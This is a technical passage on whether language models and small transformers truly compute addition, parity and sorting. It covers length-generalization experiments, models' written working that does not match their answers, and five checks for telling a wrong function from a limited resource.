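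The length at which accuracy collapses is better evidence than how steeply it falls. A calculator fails when its memory runs out, regardless of how much its user has practised. In these experiments, accuracy collapsed just past n whether n was 6, 15, 20 or 30. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but all of them had learned to process texts much longer than these sums before fine-tuning. A method tied to the lengths in the fine-tuning data would produce this pattern, whereas a general shortage of positions or precision would not follow those lengths so closely.

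With the columns marked, Qwen3-0.6B's performance declined much more gradually. Barman and colleagues stress that the column positions contain no rule for carrying. The positions only make some ways of extending the training examples easier to learn than others. Because marking the columns required retraining, the gradual decline is weak evidence about the original network.

Barman and colleagues also examined what their models represent internally. In the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a simple classifier could read the last digit of the sum from the model's internal state only 12.7% of the time, where chance is 10%. Training that rewarded the model for representing numerical structure raised this to 84.8% on numbers below 1,000. Accuracy at n + 3 and n + 4 digits was still only 0.1%, so better access to numerical information was not enough. However, the researchers caution that a longer sum tests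 both whether a model can represent longer numerals and whether it can apply the procedure to them, and that their experiments do not fully separate the two.

### Adding with a supplied rule

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues put a complete rule for addition in the prompt. The model had to add the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, write the result in front of the answer so far, drop the two digits, and repeat until no digits remained. It had to list every intermediate state and then give the sum. The researchers tested 100 random pairs at each length and turned off the Qwen models' hidden reasoning.

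Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right at 5 digits, 39% at 35 and 28% at 50. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% at 5 digits to 0% at 35. The output limit does not explain these results, because a complete record for a 35-digit sum contains about 1,900 digits, which fits easily within the 7,168-token limit even at one token per digit.

Qwen3-32B usually reached correct sums without using the rule correctly. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums had a correct record. For 55900 + 40560, it dropped the right digits at each step but wrote 0 every time and never recorded the carry at the right point. Its last state would have given 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460.

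This was typical. Over all lengths, Qwen3-32B dropped the digits it should have in more than 99.9% of steps, but wrote the correct new carry in only 49.4%, about as often as if it had always written the same one. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the value its last recorded state would return.

Barman and colleagues conclude that the models have not mastered recursion, the repeated application of a procedure to its own results. The records show that Qwen3-32B did not carry out the supplied rule. But it gave correct sums after writing incorrect records, so it has some other way to add. The experiment provides little evidence about whether this other method is general.

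Qwen3-32B's accuracy also declined fairly gradually. It was 90% at 5 digits, and with the same chance of error per digit it would have been 48% at 35 digits and 35% at 50. The measured values, 39% and 28%, are lower but do not amount to a collapse. Judged by its gradual decline, Qwen3-32B would appear to follow a rule and sometimes make mistakes, but its records show that it did not follow the rule it was given.

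A simpler rule gave similar results. To decide whether all numbers in a list are positive, one can keep a running answer that is "true" until a negative number appears and "false" from then on. Llama-3.1-70B did better on short and medium lists when the prompt stated this rule, but its accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. Small networks trained on the running answers handled longer lists than networks trained only on final answers, but they also failed eventually.

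Another test measures finding a function separately from applying it. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 word problems. When it applied these formulas to new quantities, it got 181 right with numbers of ordinary size but only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits. A model can evidently state the right function and still fail to compute its values, which supports a distinction between competence and performance for the formulas. The test doesn't show whether the model's method for the arithmetic was general.

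### Whether evidence about the mechanism can refute the claim

The claim that a network computes addition is at Marr's computational level, so it doesn't specify an algorithm. A network that adds by rotating angles on a circle instead of working through columns still computes addition. It can therefore seem that nothing researchers discover in the weights could count against the claim.

This is right for two networks that give the same output on every input, because they compute the same function whatever their mechanisms. But the claim that a network computes a function also covers untested inputs, and knowing the mechanism can let us predict the outputs there. Quirke and Barez worked out from a network's attention heads that it would get 445 + 555 wrong, and tests on such sums confirmed this. The mechanism counted against the claim because it implied a wrong output, not because it differed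 from the school method.

Evidence from the computational level can also predict outputs. McCoy and colleagues, as described by Ku and colleagues, reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency ought not to matter. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. Because the model did better on the longer list, a resource that runs out with length can't explain the difference.

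The mechanism matters unless someone has checked every input the claim covers. That is possible for the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, but not for addition of numbers of any length.

The calculator reply depends on the mechanism even more than the length argument does. The length argument is based only on the wrong outputs, but the reply is about what the same procedure would output with more of some resource, which ordinary tests don't show. Defenders of the reply have to supply more of the resource and observe the result, or examine the procedure and work out what it would do.

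An instrumentalist can avoid much of this dispute by treating "the model can add" as a summary of behaviour. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. A single wrong answer is not yet evidence of a missing capability, because unclear wording or a mistake in reading the answer could have caused it. On this view, "adds numbers of up to five digits and fails on longer ones" can be a complete description, with no further question about whether the model "really" adds.

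This is enough for many practical purposes, but the result depends on how we group the items. Gatmiry and colleagues' single-stage sorters have the capability to sort 16 numbers if we group lists by length, but not if we group them by the size of the gaps between values, because the sorters fail on consecutive integers. The analysis of the attention gave a reason to group lists by gap size, but the scores on random lists did not.

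A realist asks for more than a pattern in past results, and can disagree with an instrumentalist about what to expect next even if they agree on every test result. Yetman calls behaviour robust if small changes in the conditions would not disturb it, including changes that never occur. If an animal finds its food from many starting points, one internal map can explain all of these successes, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. Similarly, if a model applied one rule to every column, we would have a reason to expect correct answers at six digits that we would not have if it used a separate table for each column.

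### Five checks

The following checks help to decide between a wrong function and a limited resource.

1. **Is the resource separable from the procedure?** A longer scratchpad is, while an extra layer with its own weights is not. If nothing separable is in short supply, the calculator reply has no starting point. If something is, the shortage may still not be what causes the errors.
2. **Does a fixed-weights test restore correct answers?** If the network succeeds on long inputs once it has more of the resource, its weights already contained a procedure that works there. This is the best evidence for the calculator reply, provided that the change does not do the work itself, as a code interpreter does. Failure is weaker evidence, because the change may confuse the network or leave another limit in place.
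3. **Is the decline gradual?** The shape of the curve can rule out particular causes. Softmax dilution, for example, cannot explain a collapse one digit past the training range. But a hard resource limit can also produce a collapse, and a wrong procedure can decline gradually if the inputs that it gets wrong become steadily more common.
4. **Do the errors look like slips in the right procedure?** A missed carry suggests that the network carries, at least sometimes. It could also come from a fixed shortcut that ignores distant columns. One can change digits that don't affect the column in question and see whether the error remains. A slip should often disappear, while an error caused by the shortcut should persist.
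5. **Are there systematic errors inside the training range?** If a network consistently gets one kind of short input wrong, and that kind needs no extra resource, a shortage cannot be the reason. The network then does not compute the function even on the finite-range reading. Finding no such errors shows little unless the test includes rare inputs.

The fixed-weights test and the search for errors inside the range should count most, because each can directly contradict one of the two views. The table applies all five checks to earlier examples. "Open" means the work described so far gives no result.

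| Case | Separable resource in short supply | Fixed-weights test | Gradual decline | Errors like slips | Systematic errors inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity without a scratchpad | None found | Open | No, near chance soon after the range | No, fixed answers at unusual counts | Yes, at rare counts of ones |
| Addition with absolute positions | Doubtful, since positions are weights | Open | No, at most 3.1% one digit past the range | No, trained columns right and new ones wrong | None on random sums; rare carries open |
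| Single-stage sorter | None, since short lists fail too | Open | Probably | No, errors depend on the gaps | Yes, on consecutive integers |
| Two-stage sorter | No failure on longer lists to explain | Not needed | Almost no decline | No, abrupt failure at large gaps | Yes, on large gaps |
| Language models of 2024 and 2025 adding without tools | Possibly, since written working can grow | Open for addition | Yes, over tens of digits | Often, shifted numbers and close carries | Unclear, since the range is unknown |

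The single-stage sorter is the clearest case of a wrong function, but its accuracy probably still declines gradually, because small gaps become common only gradually as lists get longer. Someone looking only at the accuracy curve could mistake this for a resource slowly running out.

Trained networks do not always divide so clearly into two kinds. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained networks to make up an amount of money by always taking the largest coin that fits. In that task, the networks varied widely in how much they depended on their second attention layer, and this dependence was more weakly linked to success on longer inputs.

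For parity, the evidence favours a wrong function, since errors at unusual counts of ones occur even at familiar lengths. None of the studies above rescaled the attention of a trained parity network by log n. If the network has learned answers only for the counts that were common in training, rescaling should not help on unfamiliar counts. A clear recovery in accuracy on those counts would be strong evidence against this account.

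Addition with absolute positions is less settled. The sudden collapse in accuracy and the errors in new columns suggest a method tied to particular positions. Testing the model with its weights fixed and position numbers reused from training would help settle the question.

Large language models come closest to a person adding in their head. Their accuracy falls over a range of tens of digits, and many of their errors are ones a careless person makes on paper. Hou and colleagues split another task into separate prompts, and a similar test of addition would be easy to run.

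A model could add two 100-digit numbers in 20 blocks of five digits, with each block in its own prompt and the model itself passing the carry from one block to the next. If it were right on 99.9% of blocks, it would get about 98% of the long sums right. If a model that fails on undivided 100-digit sums came close to that accuracy, this would show that its weights already contain what each part of the sum requires and that its difficulty is with doing the whole sum in one run. Because the experimenter would choose the blocks and line up the digits, the test would not show that the model can find the columns of a long sum by itself.
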